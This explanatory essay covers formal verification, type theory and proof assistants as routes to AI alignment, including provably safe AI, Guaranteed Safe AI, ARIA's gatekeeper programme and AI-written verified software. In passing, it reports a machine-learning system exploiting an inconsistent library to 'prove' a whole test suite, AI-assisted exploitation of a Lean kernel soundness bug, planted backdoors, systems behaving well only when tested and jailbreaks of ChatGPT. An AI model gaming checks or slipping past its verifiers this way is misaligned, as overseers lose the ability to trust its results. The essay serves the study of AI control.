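# Higher-Order Logic, Type Systems and Program Verification as Routes to AI Alignment

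## What are higher-order logic, type systems and program verification?

Program verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a stated requirement on every input the requirement covers. Whereas a tester runs the program on some inputs and looks at the results, a verifier writes the requirement as a formula, proves that the program satisfies it, and has a machine check the proof. Engineers already do this for some critical software, including compilers and operating systems. Some researchers also want to use it for AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that act as people intend. They need a formal language that can express the requirements, and the main candidates are higher-order logic and the type systems closely related to it.

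A specification is a formal statement of what a system must or must not do, which someone checks the system against. Even a very small specification can be wrong, such as one for a function that returns the largest number in a list.

### Specifying the maximum of a list

Given the list [3, 5, 2], the function should return 5. A natural first attempt at a requirement is that the result m is at least every element of the list l:

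```
for every x in l,  x ≤ m
```

Now take a program that adds up the list. On [3, 5, 2] it returns 10, and 10 is indeed at least 3, 5 and 2. No element of a list of natural numbers exceeds the sum, so this program meets the requirement on every list there is, and a proof of that fact would be perfectly valid. It still doesn't compute a maximum. The requirement lacks the condition that the result come from the list:

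```
m is in l,  and for every x in l,  x ≤ m
```

Requiring only that the result be in the list would be no better, since a program that returns the first element satisfies that condition. Together, the two conditions allow only one answer. If m and m′ both met them, each would be in the list and therefore at most the other, so they would be equal.

No program can meet the full specification on an empty list, because the list has no members. Whoever writes the specification has to exclude that case or decide what the program should return. The specification also doesn't limit running time, so a program that takes a year to process ten numbers would still meet it.

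A proof of correctness must show that on every non-empty list the program halts and its result satisfies both conditions. Because there are infinitely many lists, the proof uses induction. It shows that the claim holds for lists of one element, then that if it holds for lists of length n, it holds for lists of length n + 1. Better tools for finding proofs would have produced a correct proof that the program that adds meets the weak requirement sooner, but they would not have fixed the program.

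### First-order and higher-order quantifiers

First-order logic has quantifiers over individuals, such as "for every number x" or "there is a list l". Higher-order logic also has quantifiers over functions and properties. Suppose an AI system writes programs, and its owner wants every program it may output to be a correct maximum function. Let Output(f) mean that the system may output the function f. The requirement is then

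```
∀f ( Output(f) → ∀l ( l ≠ [] → ( f(l) ∈ l  ∧  ∀x ∈ l, x ≤ f(l) ) ) )
```

This means that for every function f, if the system may output f, then for every non-empty list l, f(l) is in l and is at least as large as every element of l. The variable f stands for a function, and first-order logic has no such variables. A logician can work around this by giving every function a code c, adding a symbol for "the result of applying c to l", and quantifying over codes. But this requires axioms that fix which codes exist and how they behave, and first-order axioms cannot fully determine an infinite structure.

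Induction itself is the standard example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) opens with it. As a single higher-order axiom it reads

```
∀X ( ( X(0) ∧ ∀y ( X(y) → X(y+1) ) ) → ∀y X(y) )
```

where X ranges over all properties of numbers. Add two axioms, that 0 is not the successor of anything and that different numbers have different successors, and any two structures that satisfy all three are exact copies of each other. They describe the natural numbers and nothing else. No first-order theory achieves this, because every first-order theory with a countably infinite model also has an uncountable one. Users of first-order logic make do with an infinite supply of induction axioms, one for each property that they can write as a formula.

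### Simple, dependent and refinement types

Reasoning about properties without restriction leads to contradiction. For example, suppose a property P applies to exactly those properties that do not apply to themselves. Then P applies to itself exactly if it does not, which is a form of Bertrand Russell's paradox. The simple theory of types prevents this by giving every term a type. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) credits the theory's usual formulation to Alonzo Church's work of 1940. Basic types include ℕ for the natural numbers and bool for the truth values, and for any types A and B there is a type A → B of functions from A to B. A property of numbers is a function of type ℕ → bool. In general, a property of type A → bool accepts only arguments of type A, and it cannot apply to itself because A → bool is never the same type as A.

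The mathematician Thomas Hales (2013), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*, gives a more everyday reason for types. In untyped set theory, one can ask whether the number π, taken as a raw set, is a finite group. Types make it impossible to write that question down. Church's system contains first-order logic and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Church's Type Theory* (2006), is particularly well suited to specifying and verifying hardware and software. In this system, the example's Output has type (List ℕ → ℕ) → bool, and the f in ∀f ranges over functions of type List ℕ → ℕ.

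However, simple types alone do very little to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. The correct maximum program, the program that adds the elements and the program that returns the first element all have the type List ℕ → ℕ, so a type checker accepts all three.

A dependent type is a type that mentions values. "Vector of n natural numbers" is one, because n is a number, not a type. If the maximum function takes a vector of length n + 1, the type checker rejects any call with an empty list before the program runs. Hales gives the example of Euclidean space ℝⁿ, whose type depends on the dimension n. He writes that building a library for it takes extra work in a system without dependent types.

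A refinement type is an ordinary type restricted by a logical condition, such as "real number between 0 and 1". For the maximum, the natural refinement of the result type is

```
{ m : ℕ | m ∈ l  ∧  ∀x ∈ l, x ≤ m }
```

which also depends on the value l. The program that adds does not have this type. The extra precision has a cost. A short algorithm can determine the simple type of any term, whereas the condition in a refinement type can be as hard as any theorem. Some languages therefore allow only conditions that an automatic solver can handle. Others, such as Lean, a programming language that is also a system for writing and checking proofs, let the condition be anything and ask the programmer to supply a proof along with the value.

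### A program whose type is its specification

The Curry–Howard correspondence, also called propositions as types, lets a program pass a value together with a proof about it. Under this correspondence, a type A is a proposition, and a term of type A is a proof of it. A function of type A → B turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so it is a proof of "A implies B". Modus ponens, the rule that concludes B from A and "A implies B", becomes the application of a function to an argument. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each. A proof of "for every x, P(x)" is a function that takes any x and returns a proof of P(x). Its type is a dependent type, because the type of the result depends on x. Checking a proof is therefore the same as checking the type of a program.

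Here is the maximum function in notation close to Lean's. It takes a first element `a` and the remaining list `rest`, so the full list can't be empty. `a :: rest` means the list `rest` with `a` added to the front.

```
max (a : ℕ) (rest : List ℕ) :
      { m : ℕ | m ∈ a :: rest  ∧  ∀x ∈ a :: rest, x ≤ m }

max a []          =  (a, p1)
max a (b :: rest) =  let (m, q) = max b rest in
                     if a ≤ m then (m, p2) else (a, p3)
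```

The first two lines are the type, which is also the full specification. Each result is a pair of a number and a proof. The proof p1 has to show that a is in the one-element list [a] and is at least as large as everything in it. For p2, the recursive call supplies q, a proof that m is the maximum of the shorter list. So m is in the longer list too, and a ≤ m because the program has just tested it. For p3, the test has failed, so m < a. Everything in the shorter list is at most m, so it is also less than a. The recursion ends because every call receives a shorter list.

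A human reader would probably accept the step from "a ≤ m is false" to "m < a" without justification because it looks obvious. The step is valid for natural numbers but not for the floating-point numbers that computers use for decimals, which include a special value, "not a number", for which every such comparison is false. A type checker would reject the proof without a lemma justifying the step, and no such lemma can be proved for floating-point numbers.

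A programmer cannot replace the body of this function with the sum of the list. They would have to prove that the sum of [3, 5, 2], which is 10, is an element of that list, and no such proof exists.

### Checking a proof and finding one

Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that a fifth power cannot be the sum of four positive fifth powers. In 1966 a computer search found a counterexample, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, which Hales includes in his survey. It took almost two centuries and a mainframe to find, but can be checked with simple arithmetic. Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find, because a simple program can check whether each line follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules.

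Even for first-order logic, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. But first-order logic does have a complete proof system, in which every valid formula has a proof, so a search through all possible proofs will eventually find one.

Under its standard semantics, where "every property" really means every property, higher-order logic has no proof system that generates all the valid sentences and no others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this using arithmetic. Higher-order axioms describe the natural numbers exactly, so for any statement φ of arithmetic one can write the sentence "in every structure that satisfies these axioms, φ holds", which is valid precisely when φ is true. If such a proof system existed, one could settle any arithmetical question by running it until the sentence for φ or the sentence for "not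 φ" appeared. Kurt Gödel and Alfred Tarski showed that no mechanical procedure settles all arithmetical questions. There is even a sentence of second-order logic that has a model if and only if the continuum hypothesis holds, and the usual axioms of set theory don't settle that hypothesis.

The logician Leon Henkin restored completeness with a semantics in which the quantifier over properties ranges over a suitable collection of properties, not necessarily all of them. Every sentence that is valid under this semantics has a proof, but the axioms no longer single out the natural numbers. So some true specifications may have no proof in the system a person is using. This is seldom an obstacle for ordinary programs. Proving the maximum function correct takes a few lines, as does proving most individual facts about most code. The difficulty has been the number of such facts, a large share of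 which people had to prove by hand until recently.

Automation had taken over some of this labour well before large language models. Hales describes an experiment in which Sascha Böhme and Tobias Nipkow gave 1,240 proof goals from existing Isabelle/HOL work to Sledgehammer, a tool that passes goals to external automatic provers. With three provers running for two minutes each, it produced complete checked proofs for 48% of the goals. The change became much larger in early 2026, when Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), reported in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving had translated zlib, a widely used compression library written in C, into Lean and proved the result correct.

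### Proof assistants, kernels and the trusted base

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle/HOL or Rocq (formerly Coq), is software in which people state theorems and a machine checks the proofs. The user usually works backwards from the goal, giving commands called tactics that reduce it to simpler goals until none remain. A tactic may simplify an equation, split a proof into cases, or call an outside program that searches for hours.

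None of this machinery has to be correct, because only a small part of the program, the kernel, can certify a theorem, and it does so only by applying the rules of the logic. *Computational Logic* (Paulson, 2017) traces this design to the computer scientist Robin Milner, whose "LCF approach" lets users write their own code for constructing proofs without putting correctness at risk. In Lean, tactics and outside tools construct a proof term and the kernel checks its type, so a faulty tactic can waste its user's time but cannot bypass the kernel's check.

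Hales gives an example of why this separation is useful. Sledgehammer dropped type information to gain speed when it translated goals for the outside provers, which made the translated library inconsistent. One machine-learning system used the inconsistency to "prove" the entire test suite. Such bogus proofs do no harm in Isabelle because it rebuilds every proof from scratch inside its own logic.

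The kernel can be very small. HOL Light, the proof assistant Hales used most, has a kernel of 430 lines. Hales writes that if those lines are free of bugs, the system cannot produce a theorem without a proper proof, though he admits in a footnote that he exaggerates. The kernel is one part of what verifiers call the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to show what it is taken to show. The rest is the axioms, the specification, and the model of the machine that will run the program. For example, the proof about max concerns a mathematical function, but the computer runs compiled code, so anyone who relies on the running program also relies on the compiler.

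The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks. A user can ask for a list of the axioms behind a theorem and should see only three standard ones; an unfinished proof shows up as an extra axiom. The strictest check uses a tool named comparator. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel, and confirms that the proved statement is identical to the one in the file. The user must still trust the logic, the kernel, comparator and its sandbox. Reservoir, Lean's package registry, adds the operating system and the hardware to this list. Hardware does fail. Hales estimated that one 77-hour algebra computation in 64 gigabytes of memory should have suffered about 40 random memory errors, most of them due to cosmic rays and similar sources.

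Kernels can also have bugs. On 22 July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that let the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Days later Ramana Kumar published a machine-checked but incorrect refutation of the Collatz conjecture, which claims that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd, eventually gives 1 from any starting number. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that the proof passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post by the forum user skybrian that quotes the developers' account, Kumar produced it with AI assistance. The proof exploited a bug in the kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda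 that had already been fixed. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that comparator did not protect against the kernel bug. The next full release contained twelve kernel repairs and precautions, two of which Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) marks as fixes for bugs that affected comparator's users.

Soundness bugs like this should worry a person honestly trying to prove a theorem very little. Kumar's exploit required a program that bypassed Lean's normal input checks and fed the kernel a malformed definition, which nobody does by accident. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and the mathematics built on it did not collapse. The risk is greater with an AI system that searches for anything the kernel will accept, because that search can find holes in the checker as well as proofs. The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious"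 for this purpose. The remedy is to use several checkers, written separately. The developers' overview, Lean (2026), lists kernels in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and a false theorem has to get past all those that a user runs.

Checking a proof with more kernels does not reveal errors in the specification. If the specification in the trusted file requires only that "the result is at least every element", the program that adds the elements will pass every check.

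### A program whose numbers nobody wrote

A trained neural network is also a program, and the code people write for it is short. The code multiplies a list of input numbers by a table of numbers called weights, adds further numbers, applies a simple function such as replacing negative results with zero, and repeats this for each layer. Nearly everything of interest about the network's behaviour depends on the weights, and a large model has billions of them or more. A training algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs score well on examples.

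The maximum function again shows the difference. For two natural numbers a and b, the maximum equals r(a − b) + r(b), where r replaces negative numbers with zero. A very small network can compute this exactly if all its weights are 1, 0 or −1, and the proof takes two lines. Training on examples would more likely produce weights that are nearly right, giving, say, 0.99·r(a − b) + 1.02·r(b). On 5 and 3 this network returns 5.04, which is not in the list. On 5 and 0 it returns 4.95, which is less than 5. The network therefore violates both halves of the specification, though it works well enough for many purposes. To have a true statement to prove, a verifier would first have to choose a tolerance and a range of inputs.

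Networks also run on floating-point numbers, which complicates proofs. Lean's own floating-point type was opaque, with no definition that a proof could use, until the Lean Language Reference announced a logical model for these numbers in August 2026. The developers removed that obstacle through engineering, but the weights are harder to deal with. Whoever wrote max can explain why it has a line for the case a ≤ m, and the proof follows the same reasoning line by line. Nobody chose the weight 0.99, and in a network with billions of weights there is usually no known reasoning for a proof to follow.

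## Where in an AI system would a proof be placed, and who proposes it?

If a network's weights contain no reasoning that a proof could follow, the proof could be about another part of the system. In an AI system that balances a power grid, for example, a trained network takes the forecast demand and the state of each power station and returns a schedule of how much each station should generate. People could try to prove something about the network, the schedules it returns, the rules that schedules should follow, or how the system chooses its own replacement.

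A theorem about the network might be "for every reading within these ranges, the schedule keeps every power line below its capacity". The operators would have to prove it only once, before switching the system on, and it would cover every schedule the network returned for such readings. After retraining, they would need a new proof, because the theorem applies to only one set of weights.

Proving something about a single schedule is a much smaller job. The operators would require each schedule to come with a proof that it keeps the lines below capacity, and reject any schedule without one. How the network works would then no longer matter. However, the operators would have to check every new schedule, and they would need a safe fallback for when no proof arrives in time. If the network outputs a program, one proof covers every later run of that program.

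Theorems about norms concern the rules themselves. Suppose the rules require that hospitals lose power last and that cuts fall equally on all districts. These rules can conflict in a district that contains little except a hospital, and a proof could reveal the conflict before a shortage occurs. Such theorems would tell people whether their rules are consistent and what they require in a given case, but would not constrain the network until somebody used the rules as a specification for it or its schedules.

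The system might also write its own next version. If its designers could prove that it will only install a version that meets the specification and follows the same restriction, the guarantee would carry over to each new version without anyone having to verify it separately. This would be very useful if AI systems did most of the work of building AI systems. The theorem is unusual because the system has to reason about whether its own methods of proof are reliable.

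### Proofs from a system that nobody trusts

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the best-known argument for checking outputs, which rests on the fact that proofs are easier to check than to find. The paper's example is a 300-line Python program for the proof system Metamath that can check any proof in standard set theory in time proportional to the proof's length. An AI system can't prove a false statement, however intelligent it is, so a valid proof is just as good if a hostile system found it. People could therefore ask an AI system they don't trust for a program and a proof that the program is safe.

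George Necula proposed "proof-carrying code" in 1998. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys the recipient's policy, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Early uses covered modest properties such as type safety. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the idea to programs that do what AI systems do. They divide the work into discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. People would keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make sure it is complete. AI could do the other three tasks, though it may write the code and proof "but not the proof-checker".

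They expect that the powerful systems finally deployed will mostly not be neural networks, because the insides of language models look too messy to verify. Networks would discover the algorithms, and then either an AI system would write them out as ordinary code or reverse-engineering tools would extract them from the weights. They expect no loss of performance, because in their view networks are better than other programs at learning but no better at running what they have learned. That claim is a conjecture for anything like a language model. The task they cite on which older methods beat networks is low-dimensional interpolation, which is very different from holding a conversation.

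Tegmark and Omohundro would also build the check into hardware. A graphics processor would not run a program without a proof, and a DNA synthesiser would not fill an order without one. They place "meta-contracts" above these devices to constrain how anyone may create or change the rules the devices enforce. At the highest level, meta-contracts might encode basic human values. So their proposal eventually needs theorems about norms, and something close to theorems about successors.

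In their subtitle, Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that every valid first-order formula has a proof. Real computers have finitely many states, so they reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find that way. This is correct for a completely described finite machine, since one could in principle check every state the machine can reach. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, and the proof may be far too long for anyone to write down, so a system can be safe even if nobody ever finds the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that this could happen, and reply that people would then be relying on evidence, which an adversary can fabricate. That reply supports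 a weaker claim than the subtitle's, that proof is the best basis for confidence against an opponent who is good at deceiving people.

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro admitted that AI could not yet verify code without human help, and predicted that it soon would. Later results support the prediction. An AI has since produced the verified zlib library, and according to CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, Harmonic claims that its Aristotle model can verify programs in C and chip designs in Verilog. Specifications remain a problem. Tegmark and Omohundro think it quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but they leave for later the question of how to state "don't drive humanity extinct". An untrusted system can also choose any output that meets the specification, so it could exploit a gap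 like the one in the first attempt at specifying the maximum.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

A proof that a schedule keeps power lines below capacity leaves open whether anybody gets hurt. To state that, one needs a description of what the schedule does to the grid and the people who depend on it. A group of seventeen researchers that included Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell made this description part of a general framework. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, apply the name "guaranteed safe" to an AI system with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

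- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model

The specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should include too many possibilities rather than too few.

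Such a specification can be quite short. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a British research programme, gives an example that amounts to the following:

```
P( ∃v ( Harmed(v, World(AI, ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, World(nothing, ω)) ) ) < 1/10,000
```

Here ω stands for everything uncertain, such as the weather and equipment faults, and P is the probability over its possible values. World takes a controller and a value of ω and returns what happens. A controller is a function, so World takes a function as an argument, which the simple theory of types handles without any encoding. The formula requires there to be less than a one in ten thousand chance that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed, under the same weather and faults, if the AI had done nothing.

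If nobody controls the grid, the city goes dark, so the formula doesn't count any harm the AI does to people the blackout would have harmed. A careless controller could therefore satisfy it. Because it uses the quantifier ∃v, the formula also doesn't distinguish an outcome with one victim from an outcome with a million. Dalrymple offers it only as an illustration, and a careful engineer would compare the AI with the existing controller instead of with no controller. Still, this one-line formula needs at least two corrections, and a better prover would not have revealed either of them.

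Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. For world models, the scale runs from 0 to 5. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have audited all of it, and at level 4, somebody has proved that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The theorem about the maximum function comes close to level 5, since it depends on nothing outside the computer. One system can mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and weaker ones of society.

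Specifications range from level 0 to level 7. Level 2 is a text in ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets. Level 3 consists of hand-written formulas for limited properties. Level 4 is a logical formula in which a neural network defines some of the terms, so "harmed" would mean whatever the network classifies as harm. Level 7 would encode everything humans might want in every context.

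The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10 and begins with various kinds of testing. At levels 6 and 7, the tests would cover every possible input if they ran forever. A level 8 verifier also states how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 gives an upper bound on the probability of failure that is certain to be correct relative to the world model. This level includes proofs that the probability is zero. Level 10 also requires that humans can read the proof, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider unnecessary for formal proofs because understanding the checker is enough. They write that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. Their definition of "guaranteed safe" is looser and also admits an "asymptotic guarantee", which means only that the estimate of the risk will become right eventually. A system may therefore qualify with no guaranteed limit on the risk on the day the operators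 switch it on.

They also discuss an alternative that needs no separate world model. Tools extract a readable decision procedure from the network, and somebody proves safety properties of that procedure directly. They suspect that this will often be harder. The rules of chess fit on a page, but any procedure that plays chess well is much more complicated. Similarly, it may be easier to describe the world an AI system acts in than to describe how a capable system decides what to do. They leave this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by domain.

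### The case against relying on tests

One reason to seek a proof is that testing can miss unsafe behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and that users got around its safeguards within a day. A developer or intruder could also plant a backdoor that is practically impossible to find without knowing the input that triggers it. A system that recognised when it was being tested could behave well only during the tests.

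The difference is partly one of quantifiers. Dalrymple describes an evaluation as estimating the average rate of unsafe answers over a finite list of questions. He would prefer a bound that holds separately for every starting condition in an infinite family. A malicious user looks for the worst question missing from the list, and the average is weak evidence of how the system would answer it.

Even without an adversary, tests provide less assurance than people often think. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This slightly overstates the evidence, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would pass the same test 37% of the time. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. The result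 also applies only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

But this argument against testing also applies to proofs, since a proof would fail in the same way if its world model contained only polite drivers. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method makes assumptions about the world and that theirs at least writes them down. Sceptics such as Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), doubt that a proof based on current physics would stay relevant when physicists revise their theories.

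Their historical example is bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory eventually brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for mathematical models but weaker evidence for machine-checked proof, which bridge builders did not use.

### The gatekeeper

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder in the United Kingdom, hired Dalrymple to turn these ideas into a programme (The Next Web, April 2024). ARIA promised £59 million over four years for a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits in a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid (*Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, 2024).

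Dalrymple planned to build the gatekeeper from several copies of an existing frontier model, each fine-tuned for one job. Some copies would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would review every change as programmers review code. Another copy would search for proofs, and another would be trained to become the controller, using methods that favour networks that are easy to verify. A small, formally verified program would then check whether the proof was valid, and people would decide whether to deploy the controller.

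In this version the theorem is about the trained network. Dalrymple also allowed for a version that checks each action as the system runs and requires no proof about the main network. Before each action, the verifier must certify that a simple backup controller could still, very likely, return the grid to a safe state afterwards. If the certificate arrives in time, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup takes over, and the certificate from the previous step has already established that it can recover from the current state. So if the system starts in a recoverable state, it stays in one, by the same kind of induction that proves the maximum function correct.

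Dalrymple intended each of the programme's three technical areas to answer a different objection. Mathematicians and software developers would answer the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. A machine-learning organisation would answer the claim that verified systems can't compete economically. Teams with real applications would answer the claim that nobody would use such systems.

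He also hoped that a successful demonstration would change international politics. In a simple game, two players each choose between gated AI, which they use only with safety guarantees, and unrestricted AI. An accident is worth 0, and winning the race with unrestricted AI and no accident is worth 1. Dalrymple assumes a 50% chance of an accident with unrestricted AI and a 0.6% chance with gated AI. Gated AI also yields only about 17% of the economic benefits for ten years. Each player's expected payoff is as follows.

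| Player's own choice | Other player chooses gated AI | Other player chooses unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gated AI | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Unrestricted AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both choose gated AI, neither gains by switching, because 0.51 is less than 0.66. If both choose unrestricted AI, neither gains by switching either. To get from the bad equilibrium to the good one, the players must switch together, and certificates that each can check without trusting the other would help. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, several of which depended on each side being able to verify the other's actions.

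The good equilibrium depends heavily on the 50% risk of an accident, which Dalrymple chose as the "minimally confident" value, not as an estimate. If that risk is below about 34% and his other numbers stay the same, a player does better by switching to unrestricted AI while the other keeps to the agreement, so the cooperative outcome is no longer stable. The plan therefore needed governments and companies to agree on roughly how dangerous unrestricted AI is, and a proof about a power grid would not have established that.

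### How ARIA changed course

The largest grant was to be £18 million for the machine-learning organisation. This was to be a non-profit with strict security, because Dalrymple expected its work to make misuse easier as well as accidents rarer. ARIA paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, and published the final call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), in June 2025, but it never made the award. In an interview of 28 November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues that he would more likely than not select no team. The agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and they did.

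The work was cancelled because each frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities the organisation was meant to develop would soon arrive "by default". He was probably right about proof search, since AI companies have good reason to train models that write correct code. ARIA hoped that they would train on its tools, because a proof checker is much harder for a model to cheat than a set of test cases. But the cancelled work also included training controllers that are easy to verify, and it is less clear why companies would do that unprompted.

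ARIA then dropped the planned second round of applications in physical systems. According to the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original aim was to show a way of deploying AI that carries much less risk than an open chat service. ARIA writes that fast technical progress has since falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available", but whether a dangerous model becomes openly available also depends on what its developer chooses and what governments permit. Once such models are openly available, a safer way of deploying them protects fewer people.

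Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run it from the start, took over as director. Her new thesis of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, gives separate technical and political reasons for the programme's change of course. Because AI progressed faster than expected, the £18 million went to tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check formal models, specifications and proofs. Because "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely", the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann doesn't claim that the gatekeeper was tried and failed, and ARIA dropped the main demonstrations before they began, so the change is little evidence either way about whether a gatekeeper would work.

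The 2024 plan called for proofs about trained controllers acting on power grids and supply chains. On a later version of the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA instead invites teams to use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, under stated assumptions about the attacker. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team attacks the results. These theorems are about code, for which people already know how to write many of the specifications. Ammann still wants to reach physical systems later, though the programme ends in 2027.

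Ammann writes in her thesis that as proof search scales up, what people have to trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so part of the money goes to tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unwanted edge cases. She also lists as an open question how far the approach depends on AI systems being aligned and reliable. Tegmark and Omohundro argued, correctly, that people can check a proof whether or not the AI that wrote it is aligned. But they too wanted AI to help people write the specifications, and a proof checker cannot detect whether that help was honest.

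## What has been proved about ordinary software, and what has AI changed?

Specialists had been proving large theorems about software by hand since the 2000s when ARIA shifted its funding to security-critical software. In 2026, AI agents began to produce proofs of similar scope in weeks or months. The older projects are still the best introduction to what such a theorem covers and leaves out.

### seL4, CompCert and HACMS

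seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls which program may use which memory and devices. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof in Isabelle/HOL about its 8,700 lines of C. Their specification describes the kernel as an abstract machine. For each request that a program can make, it states how the machine's state may change, and it leaves out the data structures that do the work. The theorem is that the C code can do nothing that the abstract machine could not also do.

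To prove this, the team defined when a state of the C program matches a state of the abstract machine. They then showed that whenever two states match and the C program takes a step, the abstract machine can take a step after which the states match again. By induction on the number of steps, every run of the C program matches a run of the abstract machine.

The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including the tools the team had to build, whereas designing and writing the kernel took about two. The team assumed that the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled binary on some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler there. The abstract machine has no clock, so a kernel could meet the specification and still leak a secret through the time it takes to respond.

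CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues verified in Rocq. Its main theorem is roughly this:

```
if    compile(source) = target
and   source has no undefined behaviour,
then  every behaviour of target is one that source allows
```

A program's behaviour is its sequence of inputs and outputs, and whether it halts. A mistake such as reading past the end of an array causes undefined behaviour, after which the C standard allows anything to happen. The theorem does not cover programs that the compiler refuses to compile, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, as Leroy has pointed out. People know from using CompCert that it accepts ordinary programs.

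CompCert took about six person-years and 100,000 lines of Rocq. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and many other C compilers on randomly generated programs, and found that each of the others sometimes produced wrong code without warning. They found errors in CompCert only outside the verified part. One was in the model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the proof was valid but applied to a machine slightly different from the real one.

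DARPA, the research agency of the US military, then tested whether components like these could protect a whole vehicle. In its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which began in 2012, several teams rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They used seL4 to keep parts of the software separate, wrote much of the flight code in languages that exclude memory errors, and checked a model of which components could communicate. Professional attackers who started with full control of the part that handled the camera could not reach the flight controls. The proofs excluded whole classes of attack, but the teams proved no theorem about either aircraft as a whole, and did not establish that the control software keeps a helicopter in the air.

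### The same kind of work by AI agents

Verified kernels and compilers of this size no longer take years. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof about xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, not far from seL4's size, and wasn't designed to be verified. Working with AI agents, the team went from the idea to a finished theorem in 102 days, including the time to build the whole proof framework. The theorem covers the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed it, and a bug in the formal model of the RISC-V processor that the proof relied on.

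The xv6 proof is 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or about 240 lines for each line of the kernel, compared with about 23 for seL4. The ratio is higher partly because the xv6 proof goes down to machine instructions and partly because AI agents write longer proofs than people do. The extra length matters little as long as people don't have to read the proof.

More sophisticated programs also need longer proofs. SafeJIT is a just-in-time compiler, which writes machine code while a program is running, so a proof has to cover code that does not yet exist when the verifier starts. *SafeJIT* (2026) reports about 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, on two kinds of processor. An early version needed 45 lines of proof per line of C, and the ratio rose to 75 after the developers added optimisations to make the generated code faster.

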